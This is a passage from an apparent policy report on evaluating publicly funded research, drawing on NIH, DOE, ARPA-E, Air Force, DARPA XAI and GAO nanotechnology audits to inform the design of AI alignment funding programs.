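The economists assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most papers cited by that patent, and the average linked patent had ties to seven institutes. If a cancer drug patent cited three papers funded by the cancer institute and four funded by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, it would count as a patent for another disease, even though the second institute isn't devoted to a particular disease. The estimates for total patents were robust to excluding institutes of this kind, but a patent's label still depends on who funded the research behind it and may not match the illness the patent treats.

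Half is also much less than chance would produce. The grants came from 17 institutes, so if the patents had been spread evenly among them regardless of who paid, 16 out of 17, or 94 percent, would have fallen outside the target. The real chance figure is somewhat lower because the institutes differ in size, but targeting by disease clearly had some effect.

Azoulay and colleagues left out targeted calls like those Myers studied, so their result mostly describes scientists who proposed their own projects to an institute with a broad mission. A narrower program might produce a larger share of its results within its target area.

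### Is basic research less likely to spill over?

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) covers 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, 24 percent of which came from calls for applications. Company patents cited papers from these grants about as often as papers from other grants. This comparison measures whether companies used the research, but it doesn't measure whether they used it for the disease named in the call.

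Theoretical alignment work may still spill over into capabilities, even though it is far from any product. Li and colleagues classified a grant as disease-oriented if software matched its abstract to at least one disease term, which happened for half of the grants. Patents cited papers from 35 percent of the disease-oriented grants and 30 percent of the rest. Among the rest, studies of simple organisms were almost as likely to lead to patents as studies of more complex ones. Grants that weren't disease-oriented took longer to contribute to patents on approved drugs, but they also kept contributing for longer. If alignment theory follows the same pattern, its spillovers will take longer to appear but won't be much rarer.

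Most of the use came from people who had never received the grant. Patents directly acknowledged only 8.4 percent of the grants, and these patents belonged mainly to the universities and hospitals that did the research. Company patents cited papers from 31 percent of the grants. An alignment funder that made its grantees promise not to commercialize their results would therefore not prevent the more common route, in which companies draw on the published papers.

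### Energy grants to small companies

The US Department of Energy runs a more directed program. Under the federal Small Business Innovation Research program, it publishes about 60 topics a year describing technologies it wants, and companies with fewer than 500 employees apply to work on them. Winners first receive an award of up to about $300,000 as of 2024, and may then get a second of up to about $2 million. According to *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025), the first award comes with few conditions, but the prospect of the second encourages companies to stay near their stated objectives.

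Some US states match these grants, giving a company a further 25 to 100 percent of its award without making it compete for the money. An equally good company in a neighboring state may get nothing extra. Six states had such a policy in 2006, nine in 2012 and 16 in 2017. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) uses these policies as a natural experiment. If solar panels and wind turbines receive the same amount of federal money, but more of the solar companies happen to be in matching states, solar research gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

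The comparison would fail if states adopted matching because their local industries were about to grow rapidly. Myers (2023) reports in lecture slides that cover the study, *The Economics of Science*, that the policies weren't correlated with small companies' movements or with the amount of federal grant money. This is reassuring but doesn't test the assumption directly.

Myers and Lanahan also compared texts rather than relying on citations. They compared the wording of each Department of Energy topic with the abstracts of patents in each of the patent system's about 10,000 narrow technology classes, much as Myers had compared NIH calls with scientists' papers. They then measured how patenting in each class responded to the extra money, regardless of who the inventors were.

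For each additional patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced about three more. In the slides, $1 million in grants leads to 2.94 patents, 0.75 of them by recipients. That is $340,000 in grants per patent, or $1.33 million if only recipients' patents are counted. Myers also reports that tracing citations would miss about half of the spillovers. If something similar is true in medicine, the first of the two NIH counts is too low, because it relied on direct citations.

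According to the published abstract, 60 percent of the spillovers occur within the United States. In the slides, 60 percent is the American share of all the patents, including the recipients' own. By that count, excluding the recipients' patents, Americans would account for about 46 percent of the spillovers and foreigners for the rest. Either way, funding only domestic teams would give a government little assurance that it isn't helping foreign AI developers.

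Many of the patents were in technologies unlike the one the department had asked for. Subsurface Insights, a New Hampshire company, first received money to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers. The slides divide the patents as follows:

| Similarity of the patent's technology to the grant topic | Patents per $1 million | Share of all patents |
|---|---|---|
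| High | 1.10 | 37% |
| Medium | 1.17 | 40% |
| Low | 0.67 | 23% |

### What an on-topic patent costs

A National Academies committee drew on an earlier version of this research when it reviewed the program. One of the two researchers sat on the committee and the other was its consultant, so its estimates don't independently confirm theirs. They do show how much the price of a patent depends on how closely it has to match the topic. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* used three standards. The strict one counts only patents in the technology classes most similar to the topic, and the other two add less similar classes. These are the costs per patent, using the state matching policies:

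| Whose patents count | Strict match | Medium match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | $3.52 million | $1.27 million | $1.05 million |
| All US companies | $2.31 million | $0.45 million | $0.30 million |

When only grant recipients' patents count, a patent costs more than three times as much under the strict standard as under the loose one. The ratio is nearly four in a second set of estimates, which doesn't use the matching policies. When patents from all US companies count, the strict standard raises the cost almost eightfold. The appendix's summary of a three- to four-times increase describes only the first row, for grant recipients.

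The rows differ because most of the benefit to other companies lies outside the technology that the department was trying to advance. For each patent by a recipient, other US companies produce 2.53 under the loose standard and 0.51 under the strict one. The main report's chapter, *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, describes the strict result as half of the innovation coming from other companies, but their share is about a third (0.51 out of 1.51 patents).

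Companies in states where nobody had won a grant tended to do less work on the funded technologies, perhaps because they saw that rivals had a head start. If public alignment grants had the same effect on AI companies' own safety research, some of the funded work would only replace theirs.

The department's on-topic and off-topic patents come out of the same budget, so the table's figure of $3.52 million per on-topic patent does not mean that the department pays that amount for each one and wastes the rest of its money. But a funder that values only on-topic results should expect far fewer of them than the total number of patents suggests.

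### The same ten patents at 20 percent and 60 percent

A spillover rate also depends on how narrow the topic categories are. Suppose a government funds research on electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery, and ten patents follow.

| What the patents cover | Number | If the target is "batteries" | If the target is "battery electrolytes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery electrolytes | 4 | On target | On target |
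| Battery casings and cooling | 4 | On target | Outside |
| Water filters | 2 | Outside | Outside |
| **Spillover rate** | **10** | **20%** | **60%** |

The research is the same in both columns, so critics and defenders of the program could change its spillover rate just by relabeling the target. A narrower label could triple the rate, and calling the target "materials science" could reduce it to zero.

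The Department of Energy figures also depend on how broadly the target is defined. If only highly similar technologies count as on target, 63 percent of the patents fall outside it, but the share drops to 23 percent if medium similarity also counts. Comparing the department's rate with the NIH's figure of one-half therefore doesn't show which agency aims better, because the NIH study sorted patents among 17 institutes, while the energy study used about 10,000 technology classes and grouped them by the similarity of their wording.

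For an alignment program, the category "AI research" would give a spillover rate near zero, even if every project only made models more powerful. The narrower category "detecting deception in language models" would give a high rate, but it would count a method for detecting flattery as a spillover, even though the funder would presumably want one. A useful category has to separate results the funder wants from results it doesn't. The funder also has to write it down before the results come in, or it will be strongly tempted to redraw it.

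### A cancer grant that helps diabetes patients

The NIH has little reason to regret a cancer grant that leads to a diabetes drug. Its mission covers both diseases, so it can count both results. If the cancer findings are worth 10 units and the diabetes drug 5, the grant has produced 15 units of value.

A funder that wants AI to become safer without becoming more powerful has to subtract the harm of any capability spillover from the value of the alignment result. If the result is worth 10 units and the spillover does 5 units of harm, the net benefit is 5. If the spillover does 12 units of harm, the public would have been better off without the grant. An official at DARPA might instead count the spillover as a benefit and add it to the total.

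The NIH study also gave each patent a single primary disease, so a patent was either on target or off it. An alignment result can be both, as when the hospital team trained its model to correct its own summaries. Every result of a program could therefore be on target and also raise capabilities. A program could also produce many harmless off-target results, such as a statistical method that neuroscientists adopt. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often alignment research raises capabilities from the finding that half of medical patents concern another disease. The best evidence for that is AI's own record, which a later section covers.

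### Following AI research without patents

Patents are unusually well suited to tracing medical research. Azoulay and colleagues chose them partly because drug companies rely on patents to profit from their research, and because life-science patents cite scientific papers more heavily than patents in other fields do. A drug company has to reveal its molecule to sell it, and without a patent, a competitor could copy it. An AI company can train a better model with a method it never discloses and sell access to the model. Patenting the method would require describing it publicly, and the company would struggle to prove that a rival was using it in a private data center. Much other AI research is published as papers and free code that nobody tries to patent.

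Patents also take too long to appear. Among NIH grants from the early 1980s, only 20 percent had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, and for grants from the early 1990s the figure was approaching 40 percent. If an alignment funder waited ten years to measure its spillovers, the models in question would be long obsolete.

Tracing AI research would have to start, as the NIH studies did, with a record of what each grant produced. Funders could require grantees to put a grant number on every paper, code repository and model they release. They would then need to find out who used that work. *Science as a Public Good* (2021) traced research into news stories and government policy documents as well as patents. It matched the text of references to a database of papers, and tested the matching on a sample that people had checked by hand. An alignment funder could use the same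 method on the technical reports that AI companies publish about new models.

Software projects usually list the packages they need, so a funder could trace its grantees' code by counting the projects that list a package they wrote. The count would miss anyone who read the code and rewrote it. It would also combine uses with very different effects on capabilities, such as a university course, a safety test and a company's main training system. To separate them, somebody would have to read a sample of the projects and sort them by use.

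To trace a grant's influence on a model, the funder would need to know which earlier model the developer started from, what data it used and which training methods it applied. Developers who release their models often publish some of this, but the companies with the most powerful models, where a spillover would matter most, keep much of it secret. A government might have to ask these companies in confidence, and even then an engineer may not remember where an idea came from.

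Use alone doesn't show that a result improved a model. The most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without, and compare their capabilities and costs. This is affordable for small models, but a method's effect can change with scale, and few outsiders could pay to repeat the test on a large one.

Finally, the funder needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the grant. Applicants just below the funding cutoff could form this group, as they did at the NIH, and the funder could make the comparison cleaner by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers scored about equally. But a precise estimate requires many grants. The NIH windfall estimate drew on more than 150,000, and its confidence interval still ran from about zero to twice the estimate. A fund the size of the AI Security Institute's supports perhaps a few dozen projects,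 only some of them near the cutoff. Several governments would have to pool their records for years to get a usable estimate of the average effect.

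## Evaluations of mission agencies: narrow topics, milestones and early termination

Public funders usually pick a project, pay for it and leave the researchers alone until the grant ends. DARPA keeps much closer control by putting a program manager in charge of a technical goal. The manager chooses the teams, sets their targets and can change or stop their work. Congress copied this model for energy research in ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, and Britain copied it in ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI program. The model should appeal to alignment funders, who may want to change or stop a project once its effect on capabilities becomes clear.

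Governments have copied the ARPA model faster than anyone has tested it. The first leader of ARPA-H, the American version for health, worried about building a "cargo cult" with the trappings of an ARPA but none of its substance. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the same official called for tests of when the model works and when it fails.

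### Putting one person in charge

ARPA-E's program directors serve renewable three-year terms. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), they spend the first 12 to 18 months running inherited projects, designing a new program and inviting proposals for it, and the rest of the term managing the new projects. A director looks for an approach few people have explored, or a gap other funders have left, and pitches the idea to colleagues, who try to find its weaknesses.

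Outside experts score applications to ARPA-E, but directors don't have to follow the scores. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analyzed the agency's internal records for the Academies, found that 49 percent of the projects it chose would have missed out if it had funded applications in order of score until the money ran out. Between two proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about.

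Ignoring reviewers could lead to weaker research, because their scores carry information. The Academies cite a study of funded NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. At ARPA-E, projects chosen despite low scores showed no sign of doing worse, but too few had finished for a proper statistical test. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) later also found no significant loss in short-term performance.

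In an alignment program, a director with this freedom could turn down a highly rated proposal whose main effect would be to make training cheaper. The program's scope would depend on one person's judgment of what counts as alignment, and that person would leave after a few years. At ARPA-E, 70 percent of projects changed directors at least once. Goldstein and Kearney found no link between these changes and whether a project ended early or finished in good standing, after accounting for the type of organization, the initial award and the planned length. This finding may not carry over to alignment. A new energy director can read the technical targets in the contract, but two alignment directors could easily disagree about which interpretability results are too useful to developers.

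Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argued that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where good ideas go unexplored. They described a technology's stages with an S-curve, in which it improves slowly while people work out the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The model has less to offer a mature technology, because companies can usually see the next improvement and pay for it themselves. It also suits curiosity-driven science poorly, because a program manager there has no mission to steer toward.

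Interpretability fits this description fairly well, except that technical targets for it are hard to set. An energy program can ask for a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram, and everyone will agree on whether a team has built one. Researchers have no comparable unit for measuring how well they understand a model.

### How ARPA-E uses milestones

Before work starts, the team and the director negotiate a budget, a schedule and a list of milestones. The average award in the Academies' data was $2.3 million, and planned project lengths ranged from six months to four years. The team reports every quarter, and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover.

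In the agency's first six years, directors rated 55 percent of project quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Projects were therefore behind in nearly half of all quarters, and only 9 percent stayed green throughout.

ARPA-E rarely stopped projects for falling behind. It ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent, although 39 percent of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. Of the 25, 22 were red at the end, which suggests that missed milestones were the usual reason for stopping them. The law requires directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, as the National Academies note, but in practice directors have a lot of discretion in deciding when a project has failed.

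The ratings also show how often projects recovered:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

From these figures, we can estimate that if ARPA-E had to stop every project after two red quarters in a row, 34 percent of the stopped projects would otherwise have improved in the following quarter. This assumes that a project's next rating depends only on its current one. The estimate is probably too high, because a project that has been red for a while is likely in deeper trouble than one that has just become red. Still, some projects did recover after several red quarters and ran to full term. The Academies point out that a fixed rule might end a project because its lead scientist had been ill for a few months.

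Directors changed milestones much more often than they ended projects. When a team misses a target, the director tries to find out why, and may lower, postpone or drop the target. The director may also make later targets harder if a team meets its targets easily. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes about once a year or more. The true figures are higher, because the database didn't reliably record changes to a milestone's date or technical target. On average, projects ended up with $0.2 million more than planned and ran half a year longer.

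It's harder to say whether this management helps. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule was cut were also less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. Directors may have correctly cut the weakest projects, or the cuts may have hurt the projects by disrupting the teams' plans. The Academies had the same difficulty with milestone changes. To find out whether a new milestone helps a struggling project, one would need to know why the director changed it and compare the project with similar ones whose milestones stayed the same.

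Strict deadlines may also suit some kinds of research better than others. The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that short-term rewards and quick termination work well for improving a known method, while searching for a new one requires a long horizon and tolerance of early failure. An alignment funder could reasonably set quarterly targets for a team testing an established technique on larger models. A team looking for a new way to read a model's internal activity might spend its first year ruling out approaches, and a funder who ended the project for that reason would lose what the team had learned.

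An alignment funder might have to intervene in projects that are going well, whereas ARPA-E mostly intervenes in those that are going badly. A team could meet every interpretability milestone and be rated green, yet discover that its tool halves the cost of training a model. ARPA-E would want such a discovery to reach customers, and the Department of Energy (2025) describes advisers who help ARPA-E's successful teams find ways to commercialize their results. An alignment program could give its directors the same powers but different instructions, though ARPA-E's record can't show whether they would stop a successful project.

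### Narrow and open topics at the Air Force

ARPA-E also runs an open competition every three years for ideas outside its focused programs. Comparing the two groups of projects wouldn't show which format works better, since different people apply to each. The US Air Force offers a better comparison, because it ran open and narrow competitions at the same time and scored them the same way.

The Air Force awards grants under the same small-business program that the Department of Energy uses. Its topics were traditionally narrow and asked for very specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, it added open topics, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The initial award was about $50,000 for three months under an open topic and $150,000 for nine months under a narrow one. Winners of either kind could then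 apply for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that had just won an initial award with companies that had just missed one. As at the NIH, the budget sets the cutoff, so luck helps decide which companies near it win. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the economists found no sign that evaluators had helped favored companies clear the cutoff. Howell and Rathje weren't complete outsiders, since Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government adviser for the study.

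In simplified form, their model is:

later outcome = a × (won any award) + b × (won an open award) + adjustments for score, rank and topic

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a military contract outside the small-business program by 11.4 percentage points. The estimated effect of winning a narrow award was −8.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the difference between the two estimates was 20 points. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The economists followed them until January 2023.

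| Later outcome | Effect of winning a narrow award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | No clear effect | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital investment | No clear effect | About +12 points |
| At least one patent | Possibly negative | +8.9 points |
| A patent of above-median originality | No clear effect | +7 points |
| More awards from the same program | Probably positive | No clear effect |

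The exact effect sizes are uncertain, and the confidence interval for military contracts is wide. But the contrast between the columns held up in many alternative versions of the analysis. It also doesn't depend on open topics having drawn the best ideas away from narrow ones, since narrow awards had no positive effect on the first four outcomes in earlier years either.

Many winners of narrow awards later got patents and military contracts, but so did the companies that lost. The zeros in the narrow column therefore mean that the awards had no measurable effect on these outcomes, not that the winners achieved nothing.

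Open topics attracted different companies, which could explain their success. Their applicants were more likely to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York and to have venture capital already. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 companies that had applied for a narrow award before they applied for an open one. Winning an open award still raised these companies' chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear after the economists added controls, so differences between applicants may explain part of that result.

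They also compared narrow topics with each other. They converted the wording of each proposal into a list of numbers, measured how much the proposals within each topic varied, and counted topics with more varied proposals as less specific. Winning an award reduced patenting in the more specific topics and had a better effect in the less specific ones.

This last comparison is the study's most useful result for alignment. Funders are unlikely to run an alignment program that accepts any technology, so the practical choice is between broader and narrower descriptions of alignment. The Department of Energy's topics are also broader than the Air Force's; one was "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies." An earlier study by Howell found that the department's awards did increase innovation, but the department also funds more newcomers, so breadth may not be the whole explanation.

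None of this measures whether the research stayed on target. Howell and colleagues link awards to later success by company, so a firm that won an award for drone software and later sold the military a radio would still count as a success. A narrow award might also have produced exactly the paint the Air Force wanted without leading to a patent or an investor. The economists reply that the military can adopt a technology from the program only through a further contract, so the lack of contracts is a real failure. That argument is convincing for aircraft paint, but anyone can use a published alignment result without signing a contract with the funder.

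Some of the Air Force's successes would worry an alignment funder. The Air Force wanted dual-use technology, which companies could also sell to civilians, and venture capital investment is a sign that investors expect civilian sales. An alignment program with the same results might have helped start many companies that make AI systems more capable. The study is good evidence that very specific topics can waste money, but it doesn't show how much of an open program's output would be alignment research.

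It also isn't clear that repeat awards are a bad sign. Howell and colleagues treat them as "lock-in," because the program is supposed to be a step toward other contracts. Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who took part in several reviews of the program, disagreed in Issues in Science and Technology in 2026. They argued that a company with many defense awards may have built up rare expertise, and noted that companies in the program attract more than four dollars of other defense funding for each dollar the program gives them. The awards may not have caused that other funding, since strong companies might have attracted it anyway. But the point about expertise would apply to interpretability, where few people have the necessary skills, so a sensible funder might keep choosing the same teams.

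### Measuring one goal out of two

Milestones require something to measure, and some of what an alignment funder wants is hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991). When a person has two tasks and an employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure, the reward also discourages work on the other, because the person could spend that time earning the reward.

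Suppose a government pays a team to study why a language model gives wrong answers about medicines. The contract requires a tool that flags wrong answers and a correct explanation of what happens inside the model when it produces one. The funder can score the tool in an afternoon on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Checking the explanation might take other experts months, and they might disagree.

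The team has 40 weeks. It spends x of them on the benchmark and 40 − x on understanding the model. The funder needs both, so let the value of the project be x × (40 − x), which is zero if the team neglects either task. The team cares about this value too, but a higher score also improves its chance of a new grant. Let p be what that is worth to the team for each week it spends on the benchmark. The team then chooses x to maximize

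x × (40 − x) + p × x

The best choice is x = 20 + p/2, up to the limit of 40 weeks.

| Reward for the benchmark (p) | Weeks on the benchmark | Weeks on understanding | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark score rises with each row, so a funder who looked only at the milestones would think the project was improving. The extra weeks may also go into capabilities. The quickest way to catch more wrong answers might be to train a larger model to do the checking, which requires no understanding of the original model.

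The example assumes that the team works equally hard whatever the funder does. If a team without milestones would work only 20 weeks, split evenly, the project would be worth 10 × 10 = 100. A milestone with p = 20 that got the same team to work all 40 weeks would raise the value to 300, even though most of the work would go toward the benchmark. So the case against milestones is strongest for researchers who already care about the problem, and weaker for a contractor with other clients.

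Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and not reward the measurable task either. The cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts that Arrow examined also have the advantage of not rewarding the measurable task. Holmström and Milgrom also proposed giving the two tasks to different people, so that only those with measurable work face strong incentives. The government above could hire one team to build the tool and another to explain the model. This would have a drawback, because trying to build a tool is a good way to find out that an explanation is wrong.

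ARPA-E's directors partly solve this by asking what a team has learned as well as whether it met the milestone. This approach is only as good as the director's judgment. A director with a technical background can probably tell whether a battery team understands why its cells fail, but even specialists disagree about whether an explanation of a language model is right.

### DARPA's Explainable AI program

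DARPA faced this problem in its Explainable AI program, which it planned in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues describe the goal as helping users better understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. The program's idea of explanation was broader than interpretability, because an explanation could help a user without describing what went on inside the model.

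David Gunning, the DARPA official in charge, briefed applicants in August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) outlined two technical areas. In one, teams would build AI systems that could explain themselves, including the interface that presented the explanation. The other was for research on the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, DARPA included psychologists because it needed to know what makes an explanation effective for a person before it could judge the systems.

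The solicitation set two kinds of test problem, according to the extracts in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, an online forum post. In one, a system had to identify events of interest in mixed media such as video and text. In the other, it had to decide what an autonomous vehicle or similar machine should do in simulated missions. At the end of the program, DARPA wanted a library of software that others could develop further for "defense or commercial applications." The deliverable was fairly specific, but teams could choose their own methods of explanation.

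In a program update, Gunning (2017) listed questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" Asking these questions is more useful than asking people whether they like an explanation, because researchers can check the answers. For example, if an analyst says a system will fail on blurred images, a researcher can test it on blurred images.

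DARPA's teams tested explanations on people, usually by giving some of them the system's decisions with explanations and others the decisions alone. The teams measured whether users found an explanation satisfying and whether it helped them predict what the system would do, perform a task better and trust the system only when it deserved trust. Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to improve without any gain in understanding, because a fluent explanation can satisfy users even if it is false. A team that had to improve only that score would have been in the same position as the invented team above.

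The retrospective reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations did not always improve their performance. Explanations helped when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and when the system was wrong. The effort of reading them could also make people perform worse. The program had not found one kind of explanation that worked for everyone.

The work seems to have stayed on target by DARPA's own definition. Requiring tests with users probably helped, because a team couldn't develop a better image classifier and just describe it as explainable. But people involved in the program wrote the retrospective, and it has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much of this research would have happened anyway. Explaining AI decisions was also becoming a popular topic outside DARPA during those years.

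The program did find a capability spillover. Its planners had expected more explainable models to be less accurate, and they asked teams to make models explainable while keeping performance high. According to the retrospective, some teams found that training a model to explain its decisions could improve its performance, perhaps because the explanations gave it more to learn from. An alignment funder could have learned of this spillover only by measuring performance as well as the explanations, as DARPA's teams did.

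## Audits and dual-use reviews of publicly funded research in nanotechnology and virology

Few funders watch their projects as closely as DARPA does. More commonly, funders classify projects by topic to show how much money each topic gets, and screen proposals for work they don't want to pay for. US government agencies have counted their research on the safety of nanotechnology since the mid-2000s, and they have screened virology for dangerous projects for more than a decade.

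### How agencies counted nanotechnology safety research

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometers, where familiar materials can behave differently. Copper, for example, becomes transparent. Some of these materials may be harmful, partly because the particles are small enough to get inside cells. In 2001, the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across federal agencies. The Initiative has no research budget, so each agency pays for its own projects and reports the spending under shared categories.

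One category is for environmental, health and safety research. Its definition in the mid-2000s covered only "efforts whose primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks" from nanotechnology. That includes studying whether inhaled nanoparticles damage the lungs, but not developing a water filter made with nanomaterials, even though the filter protects people's health. The equivalent distinction in AI is between studying whether a language model deceives its users and using one to check food for contamination.

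For fiscal year 2006, the agencies reported $37.7 million of safety research, or about 3 percent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology.

### The 2008 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked that figure. For *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO staff reviewed 119 projects from the five agencies that had reported 96 percent of the money. They independently read project abstracts, grant applications and similar documents to judge whether each project was mainly about risk. They discussed doubtful projects with the agencies and sometimes changed their minds.

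They concluded that 22 of the 119 projects, or 18 percent, were not mainly about risk. Those projects had received about $6.5 million. The National Science Foundation, which funds almost every kind of science, had paid for 20 of them. Many used nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil. The government's workplace safety institute, whose work included a sensor to detect toxic gases, funded the other two.

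The agencies had an innocent explanation for most of these errors. Many of the 22 projects had started under a separate category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, which the Initiative dropped in 2004. Program managers told GAO that they had moved the projects to the safety category because nothing else fit better. This raised the safety total without anyone doing more safety research.

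The official total also left out some useful work. Between 2004 and 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. It paid for them from its operating budget, so they didn't appear in the Initiative's figures. The NIH was learning how toxic some nanomaterials were by developing ways to deliver drugs with them, but it reported that work elsewhere because the work's main purpose was medical. An alignment funder could similarly overlook useful safety results from projects that aren't labeled as safety research.

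The 97 projects that passed GAO's test still left out six of the 25 priorities that a government working group listed for safety research, including the health of people exposed to nanomaterials. The working group published its list in 2007, though, so agencies couldn't have used it to choose their 2006 projects.

### A stricter count

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, had already made its own inventory. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research* (2005), the group's scientists reviewed 161 federally funded projects related to risk to see which dangers each one addressed. They found 15 on physical injuries at work, worth $1.7 million. Only two, worth $0.2 million, were highly relevant to long-term exposures that might cause disease. A later Pew report cites the group's estimate that all "highly relevant"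 risk research came to $11 million in 2005, about 1 percent of the Initiative's budget.

The group repeated the exercise when the government published a safety research strategy in February 2008. It judged that only 40 percent of the strategy's projects were highly relevant to risk and that the other 60 percent had "tangential relevance," according to *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008). Maynard (2008), the group's chief science adviser, testified to Congress that April and put spending on highly relevant research at $13 million for 2006.

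There were then four different totals for the same year:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| The government's 2008 strategy | Projects it considered relevant to risk | $68 million |
| Agencies, in their budget reports | Projects they considered mainly about risk | $37.7 million |
| GAO | Projects at five agencies that GAO agreed were mainly about risk | $30.5 million |
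| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | Projects "highly relevant" to risk | $13 million |

The highest total is more than five times the lowest. GAO's test is probably the easiest to apply consistently, because outsiders can often tell from a proposal what a project is mainly for. Whether a project is "highly relevant" depends more on which risks the reader considers important, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was pressing the government to spend more on risk research. But its complaint about long-term disease was useful, and GAO's percentage couldn't reveal that problem. A government that announces a total for alignment research should expect similar arguments unless it also publishes the project list and the test it used.

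### What changed after the audit

GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy give agencies better guidance on what to count. The office generally accepted the findings but replied that the categories were open to "reasonable, different interpretations" and that agencies already had extensive guidance. It also doubted that more detail would improve coordination. The office issued no new guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

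GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reviewed projects from fiscal year 2010 and found that 43 of 236, again 18 percent, were not clearly about risk. Those 43 projects accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million that agencies had reported to GAO.

| Agency | Doubtful projects, 2006 | Doubtful projects, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 20 of 66 | 20 of 49 |
| Food and Drug Administration | Not reviewed for labeling | 9 of 29 |
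| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 0 of 2 | 6 of 11 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 of 10 | 3 of 32 |
| National Institutes of Health | 0 of 18 | 3 of 58 |
| Workplace safety institute | 2 of 23 | 2 of 49 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Not reviewed for labeling | 0 of 8 |
| **All** | **22 of 119 (18%)** | **43 of 236 (18%)** |

The matching percentages are partly a coincidence, since the later audit covered more agencies. At the National Science Foundation, the doubtful share rose from 30 to 41 percent. The foundation's officials said they had reported any project with some relevance to safety, a much looser test than the official one. The FDA and the workplace safety institute reported all their nanotechnology research as safety research because they considered safety their mission.

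These habits also make it hard to tell how fast safety research grew. The reported total rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. About 15 percent of the increase came from the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which the earlier totals had left out.

Drug research gave the auditors the most trouble. In projects on medicines made with nanotechnology, GAO couldn't tell how much of the work concerned safety and how much concerned effectiveness. The US health department pointed out that the law requires regulators to judge a drug's safety and effectiveness in relation to each other. The written guidance didn't say how to count such projects.

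Some agencies divided the money for a mixed project between categories, but the NIH had a policy against splitting a single project. Neither approach solves the problem when the same experiment serves both purposes, as in much alignment research.

### Relabeling by agencies and by researchers

The 22 projects in the 2008 audit are good evidence that agencies relabel existing work when their categories change, because the managers themselves explained what they had done. The audit is weaker evidence about whether researchers rewrite old projects to suit a fashionable call. GAO relied heavily on abstracts and grant applications, so a well-relabeled project would have passed.

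Researchers could easily have relabeled their projects as safety research. The NIH found its nanotechnology safety projects partly by searching for keywords, and it missed one relevant subproject because the abstract didn't contain any of them. Such a search can also pick up irrelevant projects whose abstracts contain the right words. This doesn't show how often relabeling happened.

Project titles aren't much help either in telling whether money went to safety work. A list of 2009 projects from the National Nanotechnology Initiative includes $300,000 for an Alabama research infrastructure project called "Nano/Bio Science and Sensors." The money could have paid for the safety part of a larger project, or for general equipment with a safety label.

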